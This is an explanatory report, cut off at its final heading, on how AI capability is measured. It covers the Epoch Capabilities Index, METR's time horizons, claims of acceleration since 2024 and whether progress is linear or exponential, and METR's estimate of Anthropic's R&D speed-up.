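Designers usually write a new benchmark so that current models fail most of it, and Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that models haven't saturated. Developers then train their next models with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Krakauer calls the result a moving battery of tests and notes that intelligence tests for people lack this feedback loop.

Education researchers face a similar problem when they join tests from different school years, which they call vertical scaling. No single test suits both seven-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds, so they link each year's test to the next through shared questions or pupils. The test results offer little help in choosing a method, but the choice can decide whether children seem to learn faster or slower as they get older. Choosing a different curve from the table can have this effect. If pupils average 27%,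 50% and 73% on the same test in three successive years, they progress steadily under the logistic curve but speed up under the Gompertz curve.

The ECI is based on much less data than a school test. A school test may have hundreds of questions, each with thousands of answers, while the ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question and covers a few hundred models. The data is weakest for the newest benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its estimates of their difficulty are probably too high, because few models have scored well on them yet and most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

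New benchmarks can change the slope of the measured trend even if the models improve steadily. Suppose the best models gain one unit of capability a year. On an older benchmark with a discrimination of 1, their log-odds of success (the logarithm of successes divided by failures) rise by 1 a year. On a newer benchmark with a discrimination of 1.5, they rise by 1.5. If the index's estimates of both discriminations are correct, dividing by them gives a gain of one unit in both cases. Treating both discriminations as 1 would make progress seem to speed up by half when the newer benchmark replaces the older one.

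A change in the skills that benchmarks test can also make progress appear to accelerate, even when the benchmarks' discriminations are correct. Suppose that models' recall of facts improves by one unit a year and their reasoning by two. If the older benchmarks test both skills equally and the newer ones test only reasoning, the measured rate rises from 1.5 units a year to 2, although neither skill is improving faster.

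### The acceleration of 2024 on four measures

Most claims of a recent acceleration concern 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted two connected straight lines to the best models' scores over time and estimated from the data that the lines meet in April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year before that date and 0.69 after it, or 1.95 times as much.

The paper had set a doubling as its threshold for detecting an acceleration, so this result falls just short. The method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations without one, on average. Even if it caught every real acceleration, a detection would raise a 50% prior probability of acceleration to only 72%.

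Comparing a few famous models makes the change look much larger. The index rose by 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 20 in the next 13 and a half months, a fivefold increase in pace. This is partly because GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals at first. Claude 2, released four months later, scores about 120 points.

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration on four measures.

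| Measure | What it draws on | Sign of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Strong |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks with human times | Strong |
| Combined mathematics index | Questions from several mathematics benchmarks | Strong |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | None |

The analysis compared eight possible trends. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. Another used two unconnected lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The other five were a line with at most one bend and four curves that speed up smoothly: a log-augmented line, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential.

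To choose between the trends, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits past data well but predicts badly. The results are still uncertain because some of the first fits used only four or five data points.

Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best across the three measures that showed an acceleration. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, so Epoch AI gives no precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, the single straight line predicted best.

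Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, but the bend in the founding paper comes in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview. A sudden jump in September could still produce a bend in April, because the paper fits connected lines, which can't represent a jump and so must steepen earlier to reach the new level. With the paper's slopes, a jump of 0.14 units, or about 3 points on the index, would be enough.

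### Whether the tests bent the line

The benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models. From 2024 onwards, designers released many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the kinds of task reasoning models excel at. These newer benchmarks distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as those from before 2024. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the change in benchmarks rather than from the models.

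Underestimated discrimination could account for part of the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a small penalty in the earlier version of the index that pulled discriminations towards zero. Without this penalty, the newer benchmarks' discriminations are about twice those of the older ones, instead of 1.5 times. If twice is correct, the index overstated recent gains by about a third compared with earlier ones. Correcting for this would reduce the acceleration in the founding paper from 1.95 to about 1.5. That estimate is rough because refitting the index would also change the capability scores, but it suggests that the penalty doesn't explain all of the acceleration.

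A change in the skills that the benchmarks test could explain more. If so, a single number should describe models less well after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer finds this decline on four benchmarks, where the strongest common factor explained 92% of the variation in scores between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% from September 2024 onward. The later figure comes from only four models, though, and some of the tests were close to saturation by then, which weakens the correlations between scores even if the models' skills haven't diverged.

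Larger studies offer mixed evidence on how well one number can summarise a model's abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on benchmarks of different abilities. Tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge often ranked the models about as similarly as two tests of the same ability did. Shifting from knowledge benchmarks to reasoning benchmarks might therefore change the order of models very little, though it could still change the gaps between them. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. They predicted models' answers better with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark than with a general ability alone. The ECI uses only a general ability, so it can count progress specific to the new benchmarks as general progress.

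METR's chart also combines different collections of tasks, so it may not provide independent support for the acceleration. Roughly the shortest quarter of its tasks are single steps of software work, and most of the rest are longer tasks from a different collection. Models' success rates started to rise faster around when the best models had mastered the short tasks and were improving mainly on the long ones.

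Long tasks may separate models more sharply because they require many correct steps in a row. If an agent's chance of getting each step right rises from 98% to 99%, its chance of completing a 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. On a log-odds scale, the gain on the whole task is 1.4 times as large as the gain on each step. Steady improvement on single steps would therefore look faster once long tasks dominated the results.

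METR's curve also doesn't seem to fit both kinds of task well. If all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks are counted as successes, its estimated 50% time horizon falls by about a quarter, although a better record should not shorten the horizon. It falls because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The other two measures also fit this explanation. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark with low discrimination and no join between old and new tests, shows no acceleration. The mathematics index, which combines MATH Level 5 from 2021 with more discriminating benchmarks from late 2024 onward, does show acceleration. If a change in the tests affected the ECI, the mathematics index and METR's chart in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures. The current ECI also includes METR's results among its inputs.

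### The case for a real acceleration

The timing supports Epoch AI's view that the models changed. Within a few months, developers began relying more on reinforcement learning, letting models use more computing power on each answer, and training them to reason at length. Epoch AI reached similar conclusions with four ways of preparing the data, including one designed to keep more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Its explanation for WeirdML V2 is that developers haven't focused their recent training on working under the benchmark's limits, which are five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not show up in its data.

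Testing the same model with and without extended reasoning gives better evidence for part of this view. In the results Epoch AI collected, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 36% of the OTIS competition problems without extended reasoning and 78% with it. The date and the questions were the same in both conditions, so a change in the test can't explain the difference. With extended reasoning, the model's ECI score also rose from 138.1 to 142.5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 136.2 to 139.2.

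These gains of 3 to 4 points equal about three or four months of average progress. They also match the jump of about 3 points that would have put the bend in April 2024. The one-off jump is therefore fairly well established, at least for tasks like those on the index. The faster growth afterwards matters more for forecasts but has weaker support, because testing one model in two ways does not measure how fast later models improved. It made little practical difference at first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that a straight line fitted to data up to September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's models.

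Researchers could test whether new benchmarks caused the apparent speed-up in 2024 by giving one fixed set of tasks to models released from 2023 onwards, including recent ones that don't reason at length. The tasks would need to range from ones that GPT-4 could just solve to ones that the newest models fail, with enough questions at every level of difficulty, and similar discrimination and the same mix of skills throughout. If progress still sped up in 2024, new benchmarks could not be the cause. The way the index links different tests would be the likely explanation if the speed-up disappeared.

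Such a study would be expensive, and some of the older models are no longer available. A cheaper check is to refit the existing data with the Gompertz curve, or without any penalty on discrimination, and see how much of the bend remains. The separate versions of the ECI for mathematics and software can't help, because Epoch AI scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Even if the acceleration is confirmed, it might be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. To show that AI progress sped up more generally, researchers would need to run the same test on tasks that are harder to grade, such as judging a research plan.

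## Whether the trend is linear or exponential

The two best-known charts of AI progress seem to show different trends. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line, apart from the bend in 2024. METR's time horizon, plotted in hours, stays close to zero for years and then rises steeply. People who know only one of the charts may therefore expect steady or explosive progress, depending on which one they know.

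### One trend in two units

The two measures rise together at a nearly constant exchange rate. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the same figure for the 80% horizon. In symbols,

ECI = constant + 5 × log₂(80% horizon)

A rise of 15 points a year therefore means three doublings a year, or one every four months. The next table shows an invented series of models improving at that pace.

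| Year | ECI | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 5 minutes |
| 1 | 145 | 40 minutes |
| 2 | 160 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 3 | 175 | 42 hours 40 minutes |

For the same models, the index rises 15 points every year, while the horizon grows by 35 minutes, then 4 hours 40 minutes, then more than 37 hours.

The measured trends roughly confirm the exchange rate. In the index's founding paper, the best models gained about 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and 16.4 after it, converted to the published scale. At 5 points per doubling, those rates imply doubling times of 7.2 and 3.7 months, close to METR's original estimate of seven months and its latest of 3.6. Choosing a convenient exchange rate could have made one of these pairs match, but not both. The agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the periods differ and the index now includes METR's results among its inputs.

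The rate also depends on METR's choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. Changing the tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. At 5 index points per doubling, 131 days corresponds to 14 points a year and 165 days to 11.

A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* argues that if AI progress is linear, the index is more likely than the logarithm of the time horizon to show a straight line, because the index uses more data from more kinds of task. This is a good reason to prefer the index as a measure of general ability, but the shape of the trend still depends on whether we should count capability in index points or in hours.

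### Steady gains and people's working time

One argument for a linear trend is that the exponential describes how people work through tasks rather than how AI improves. Each 6-percentage-point increase in the raw share of METR's tasks that a model solves corresponds to about one doubling of the model's time horizon, so a chart of that share looks much like METR's chart of the horizon on a logarithmic axis.

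METR's tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, a span of about 17 doublings. Each doubling contains roughly the same number of tasks, or about 6% of the total, so a model that masters the next doubling raises its score by about 6 percentage points. Tenfold growth in the horizon, or 3.3 doublings, therefore raises the score by about 20 points.

This alone doesn't make the exponential trend an illusion. METR timed people independently of the AI results, and AI systems did worse on tasks that took people longer. If human time were unrelated to difficulty, solving more tasks would not have meant solving longer ones.

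The argument then turns to the people. Someone fluent in Spanish might read a page of a Spanish novel in two minutes, while a beginner with a dictionary might need two hours. Few would say that the fluent reader is 60 times as intelligent, or even that 60 is the right number for the difference in skill. Research on test-takers supports this picture. Completion times for one task usually differ between people by ratios, and a common statistical model makes time an exponential function of difficulty and ability:

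human time = c × b^(D − A)

Here *D* is the task's difficulty, *A* is the person's ability, and *c* is a constant. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies the time by *b*. In METR's data, people's times on the same task also differ by ratios.

Now suppose that AI ability rises in a straight line, so that the difficulty AI systems can handle increases by *s* units a year. Then

horizon after t years = starting horizon × b^(s × t)

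The horizon grows exponentially even though AI ability does not. Its growth rate depends on both *s*, which describes AI, and *b*, which describes people. If each additional unit of difficulty makes people take ten times as long, the horizon of AI systems that gain one unit a year grows tenfold a year. If it makes people take only twice as long, the same systems' horizon doubles each year.

The factor *b* may depend on which people METR times. A contributor to *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* suggests that if two tasks take newcomers 10 and 20 minutes, the times for people who know the code may differ by more than a factor of two.

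The argument is plausible, but METR's data can't prove it. The data fit equally well if we define ability as the length of task an AI can complete, and by that definition ability has grown exponentially. The argument does show that an exponentially growing horizon is compatible with steady improvement in AI, so the shape of METR's chart alone is not evidence that capability is accelerating.

### A step larger than all earlier progress

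Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes, a difference of 426 minutes. If each minute counted as an equal unit of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

Part of this is noise, because the estimate for Opus 4.6 has a very wide margin of error. On the 80% horizon, the step is only about 40% as large as all the progress before it. But the same problem appears in the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5, which was also larger than all the progress before it, on both horizons and with narrower margins of error. Any quantity that doubles every 3.6 months gains as much in the latest 3.6 months as in all the time before.

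Even with the usual caveats about METR's tasks, the last step is still larger than all the earlier ones. If real work is ten times harder than those tasks, for example, both horizons shrink to a tenth, which leaves the comparison unchanged.

The objection relies on judging which gaps are larger, which people can often do without being able to measure them. For example, most people would agree that a beginner is further from a concert pianist than one concert pianist is from another. If we trust such a judgement here, minutes are not an interval scale of capability.

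That doesn't make the logarithm the right scale. On a square-root scale, Opus 4.5 would score 17.1 and Opus 4.6 would score 26.8, so the last step would be smaller than the progress before it. Growth on that scale would still be exponential, with a doubling time of 7.2 months instead of 3.6, and the same objection would apply to any two models 7.2 months apart.

### When hours are the right unit

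Employers pay for time. At $100 an hour, a 293-minute job costs about $490 and a 719-minute job about $1,200. If the horizon represents the price of the longest job that a model has an even chance of completing, the step to Opus 4.6 really was larger than all earlier gains combined. On this reading, doubling the horizon matters even if it takes only a small gain in ability.

People may also judge ability on a logarithmic scale. A sound with ten times the power doesn't seem ten times as loud, and our sense of ability may compress large differences in the same way. Opus 4.6 could then be more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5 without seeming so. But the same reasoning would have to apply to people. An expert who works ten times as fast as METR's testers would be ten times as capable, and an AI system could be a hundred times better than the average professional while still being far below the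 best.

Economic effects could show which unit is more useful. AI companies' revenue and spending have grown roughly exponentially, as the time horizon has, but an effect on total employment is much harder to see. Productivity has followed the time horizon only loosely. As the time horizon rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers went from finding a slowdown of about 20% with AI to finding a speed-up of about 20%, though the speed-up figure has many caveats.

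In company data, AI time horizons on real work are much shorter than test-based estimates. Naam finds that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on internal research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from capability indices are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the ratio stayed at 33, the horizon on real work would trail the estimated horizon by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. Naam finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026. This is evidence against applying METR's doubling time to a company's work, although a few months of data from one company can't establish a long-term trend.

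### Curves that level off

Some critics of exponential claims prefer an S-shaped curve. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post, objects to fitting exponentials to scores that can't exceed 100%. One of its examples is GDPval, a benchmark that measures how often judges prefer AI work to that of human professionals. The fitted curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% in early March 2026, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later.

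The post is right to reject these curves, but it also treats the S-shape as evidence that AI improvement is slowing. Scores can level off because the test has a maximum score, even while ability keeps rising at the same rate. In the first section's invented example, ability rose by the same amount every year and the test scores still formed an S-curve.

A time horizon has no maximum, so a levelling-off would be more informative than in a measure that has one. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point, where the horizon gains the most minutes per month, was June 6, 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but that curve's inflection point was far in the future.

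The two teams measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues fit their sigmoid by minimising the squared error in minutes. A 5-minute miss counts the same for GPT-4, whose horizon was about 4 minutes, as for a model with a three-hour horizon, so the newest models dominate the fit. The mean squared error is 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, since METR didn't try to minimise errors in minutes.

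Their other model explains why growth might look exponential before it stops. It multiplies an AI model's basic ability by a boost from reasoning, and each follows its own sigmoid. Basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then levels off. On this account, growth continues only if a new breakthrough arrives each time the gains from an old one run out.

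Ge and colleagues offered these curves as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and asked that later data be used to decide between them. Those data are well above both curves. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 1.5 hours, so if the best models were at 1.5 to 2 hours at the inflection point that June, the single sigmoid should level off at 3 to 4 hours. METR had already estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at nearly 5 hours before the paper appeared. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and Faisal reports about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026.

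The two-part model's forecast is only slightly better. METR's original seven-month trend, starting from GPT-4's 4 minutes, gives about 3.5 hours for July 2026. Reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, and basic ability has little left to gain, so the combined curve should level off at roughly 7 hours. Astra's 40 hours relies partly on estimated human times, but those would have to be almost six times too long for the forecast to be right. The seven-month exponential is also too low, giving about 4 hours for September 2026.

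A sigmoid with a higher ceiling remains possible. In a sigmoid, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = initial rate × (1 − horizon / ceiling)

If the time horizon had a ceiling of 1,000 hours, its growth at 40 hours would be only 4% slower than a pure exponential. METR's measurements are far too noisy to detect that difference, so a good exponential fit today is weak evidence against levelling off later.

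Whether the curve has an inflection point also depends on the axis. A sigmoid in minutes has one, but the slope of its logarithm falls from the start, so the inflection point disappears on a log scale. Even a perfect fit would therefore not have shown that AI progress in general was fastest in June 2025. A complete halt would still look flat on every axis.

Progress could also slow without stopping. If ability rises with the logarithm of money and computing power, exponentially growing investment produces a straight line on an index like the ECI. If investment then grew a third as fast, the line would become a third as steep, but AI systems would keep improving.

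### Faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the one before. They imagine a system that almost always completes projects that take a professional 10 years. If the doubling time were fixed, progressing to 160-year projects would take as long as any other four doublings, yet it is hard to think of a skill that the longer projects need and the shorter ones don't. Going from 6-minute tasks to one-hour tasks might require many new skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, while going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks might require few. If AI systems acquire skills at a steady rate and each doubling requires fewer new ones, the doublings speed up.

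A small change in this assumption makes a large difference. The next table starts from a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Horizon reached | Fixed doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Each doubling 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of work (160 hours) | 7 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| A year of work (2,000 hours) | 20 months | 16 months | 13 months |
| Ten years of work | 32 months | 22 months | 16 months |
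| Any length at all | Never | 36 months | 18 months |

The last row comes from adding up the doubling times. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36 months, even though the number of doublings is infinite. METR's researchers left such a forecast out of their 2025 paper because they had no basis in the data for choosing between 10% and 20%.

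The argument about skills is weaker if skills come in degrees. An AI system at 50% of the human level in planning may move to 60%, then 70%, and continue past 100%, instead of acquiring the skill once and for all.

An infinite horizon may also reflect a limit of the human reference rather than faster AI progress. In chess, a comparable measure would be the thinking time per move that a grandmaster needs to beat the best program. That time would have risen as programs improved and become infinite once no amount was enough to win, even if programs were still improving at their usual pace.

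AI also does not need an infinite horizon on METR's definition to surpass people, because METR bases task lengths only on successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which had defeated many able mathematicians. A system that solved half of all problems of that kind might be better than any human mathematician, yet its horizon would be only seven years.

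The data in Epoch AI's comparison of trends don't clearly favour accelerating curves. One of these curves was an exponential fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, which would make the horizon itself grow as the exponential of an exponential. Across the measures that sped up, none of the accelerating curves predicted better than separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models.

The past year provides a rough test of whether the doubling time is still changing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models up to the end of 2025. The horizon then doubled about three times between Opus 4.5 and Astra. If each doubling had been 10% shorter than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 2.6 months, but METR's latest figure is 3.6. There is also no sign of the slowdown the post described as a possible scenario, with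 seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. The margins of error are wide and METR changed its tasks in between, but the results look more like a single speed-up in 2024 than continuing acceleration.

### Sudden jumps from all-or-nothing scoring

An earlier debate about language models was about how researchers score answers. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. For example, a model asked for a ten-digit number may get no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its average score is p¹⁰.

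| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |

The left column rises by 10 points at every step, while the right column barely moves at first and then rises steeply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same contrast in Schaeffer and colleagues' results, where sharp jumps in exact-match accuracy became smooth curves when they measured the probabilities that models gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues granted that some jumps might be real.

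Later studies suggest that some sudden improvements are not just a result of how performance is scored. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It used accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability given to the correct choice and the Brier score. On all three, performance began to improve only after the model's error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Their errors at addition still fell into clusters under a continuous measure, so pass-or-fail scoring alone had not created the clusters.

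A long flat stretch followed by improvement is stronger evidence against a linear trend than a steep curve is. Rescaling the axis can make a steep rise look gentle, but it cannot make a truly flat stretch rise. Researchers still have to rule out small early gains that their tests were too coarse to detect.

### Claims that survive a change of scale

Claims about AI progress can be sorted by whether they stay true under every order-preserving transformation.

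| Claim | Survives? |
|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Yes |
| AI systems reached the expert level in March | Yes |
| They took 18 months to get from the novice level to the expert level | Yes |
| Performance stopped improving, or fell | Yes |
| Progress is linear, or exponential | No |
| Progress sped up, slowed down or passed an inflection point | No |
| The latest step was the largest so far | No |
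| Model B is twice as good as model A | No |

The claims that fail can still be true of a specific quantity. For example, "The length of task that AI systems can complete, in METR's human hours, doubles every 3.6 months" is a claim about hours, and it may be what an employer wants to know. It becomes doubtful when someone leaves out the hours and says that AI itself is growing exponentially.

One kind of claim about speed also holds on every axis. If one developer took 12 months to get from the novice level to the expert level and another took 6, the second was faster over that stretch. But if a single developer took 12 months to get from novice to expert and 6 more to get from expert to world champion, it didn't necessarily speed up, because the second stretch may have been shorter.

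## Anthropic's reported speed-up, measured against its own past

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was improving its AI systems about twice as fast as before. The reference level is Anthropic's own earlier pace. Whether the later pace was faster depends on the scale used to measure progress in both periods.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on an investigation that ran from August 12 to October 29. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave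 it free access to Claude.

The main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote the report's plainer statement that, on benchmarks, Anthropic seems to have made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

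Most of the METR staff on the project think, based on the interviews and other internal data, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They attribute most of the increase, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but call that share very uncertain.

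Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

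### Years of progress as a unit

A speed-up of this kind is a ratio of two slopes:

speed-up = points per year after the break / points per year before it

"Years of progress" is the same calculation in different words:

years of progress = points gained / points per year before the break

Suppose an index rose by 15 points in the year before the break and by 28.5 in the year after it. The speed-up is 1.9, meaning the second year contained 1.9 years of progress at the previous year's rate. This ratio doesn't depend on the index's zero or unit, which are arbitrary.

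The length of a "year of progress" still depends on which past years set the standard. Overestimating the old pace also distorts the speed-up more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the old pace was really 12 points a year instead of 15, the speed-up rises from 1.9 to 2.4, while an old pace of 18 lowers it only to 1.6. This may be part of why METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it.

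### Which models set the old pace

Epoch AI's public scores show how much the starting point can matter. The next table gives Anthropic's pace up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which scores 142.5 with extended reasoning. Epoch AI puts the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, and the other scores appear earlier in this report. The last column assumes that Anthropic has since gained 19 points a year.

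| Model that starts the old slope | Score | Points per year up to Sonnet 4.5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 (July 2023) | 119.9 | 10.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 139.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

The table shows why a short reference period is risky. The last row covers only seven months in which Anthropic's scores rose slowly, and that alone raises the speed-up to 3.4. Starting the period in 2023 rather than mid-2024 makes almost no difference. The scores in the table aren't AECI scores, though, and a line through many models would be steadier than one drawn between two.

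The position of the break matters too. Suppose a developer gains 10 points a year until April 2026, then 28 points a year until October 2026.

| Break placed in | Average pace before | Average pace after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| October 2025 | 10 | 19 | 1.9 |
| April 2026 | 10 | 28 | 2.8 |

An analyst who put the break in October 2025 would report a speed-up of 1.9, although the developer's pace didn't change until the following spring. Anyone who picks the break because the line looks steepest after it will tend to exaggerate the change. For Anthropic, there is at least a separate reason to choose October 2025. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Claude became good enough around then to write code on its own for hours at a time.

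### A jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same scores differently. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Rodriguez reports that Ord finds a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for that gain.

Suppose the index used to rise 10 points a year, then rose 19 in the year after the break. If all 19 points came from ordinary progress, the pace was 1.9 times the old one, and at that pace the index would rise another 19 points the next year. But if 5 of the points were a one-time gain from the size of one model, ordinary progress contributed only 14, or 1.4 times the old pace, and would add another 14 the next year. The first and last scores fit both explanations equally well.

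Later models can help separate the two. If the jump was a one-off, their scores should rise at roughly the old pace from a higher starting point. METR had scores for three later models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, with training runs that ended between July and October 2026.

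According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model's release), and METR's figure is higher because it includes the new internal models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out. The internal models do count against that reading, but they don't refute Ord's, in which the line is still 1.4 times as steep.

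Including unreleased models also makes it important to date every model the same way. Suppose a company makes steady progress and always releases a model three months after training ends. If an analyst dates the older models by release and the newest by the end of training, 15 months of progress will appear to have taken 12, a false speed-up of 1.25 times. Dating every model by the end of training would avoid this.

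### What a point is worth after the break

The ratio of slopes is meaningful only if a point stands for the same amount of progress before and after the break, which requires an interval scale. In the earlier example, the index rose 15 points in one year and 28.5 in the next, a ratio of 1.9. If the index started at 130 and each point above 145 is worth half as much as a point below it, the second year's gain equals only 14.25 of the earlier points, so progress slowed slightly.

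| | Start | After one year | After two years | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published points | 130 | 145 | 173.5 | 1.9 |
| Points above 145 count half | 130 | 145 | 159.25 | 0.95 |

The speed-up disappears, and progress slows slightly. But every model keeps its rank, and the developer passes each rival's score on the same day as before.

The same gains look much more dramatic when measured by METR's time horizon. At 5 index points per doubling, a horizon of 1 hour would rise to 8 hours after one year and about 416 hours after two, so the second year's gain would be 58 times the first's.

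A halving exactly at the break would be a strange coincidence, but a smaller distortion is plausible. Epoch AI's earlier index may have overstated recent gains by about a third. If the AECI did the same with gains after October 2025, the speed-up would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4.

But METR also describes evidence that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated the growth in what models can do in the real world. Rodriguez gives METR's example from mathematics, where score growth has not sped up much even though AI systems are now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Saturated tests could produce this pattern.

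The 95% interval reflects uncertainty in the growth of AECI scores, but not in how much each point should count. If points above the break counted half as much, the whole interval would shrink from 1.5–2.8 to 0.75–1.4. The interval also doesn't cover every choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks and left out certain models, and almost every version gave a result of around 2.

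Changing the benchmarks tests part of the problem, because each set produces a slightly different spacing. Refitting the AECI with a Gompertz curve would be a stronger test. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for more uncertainty than the statistical interval, but it applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. METR is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work.

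### Catching up with rivals

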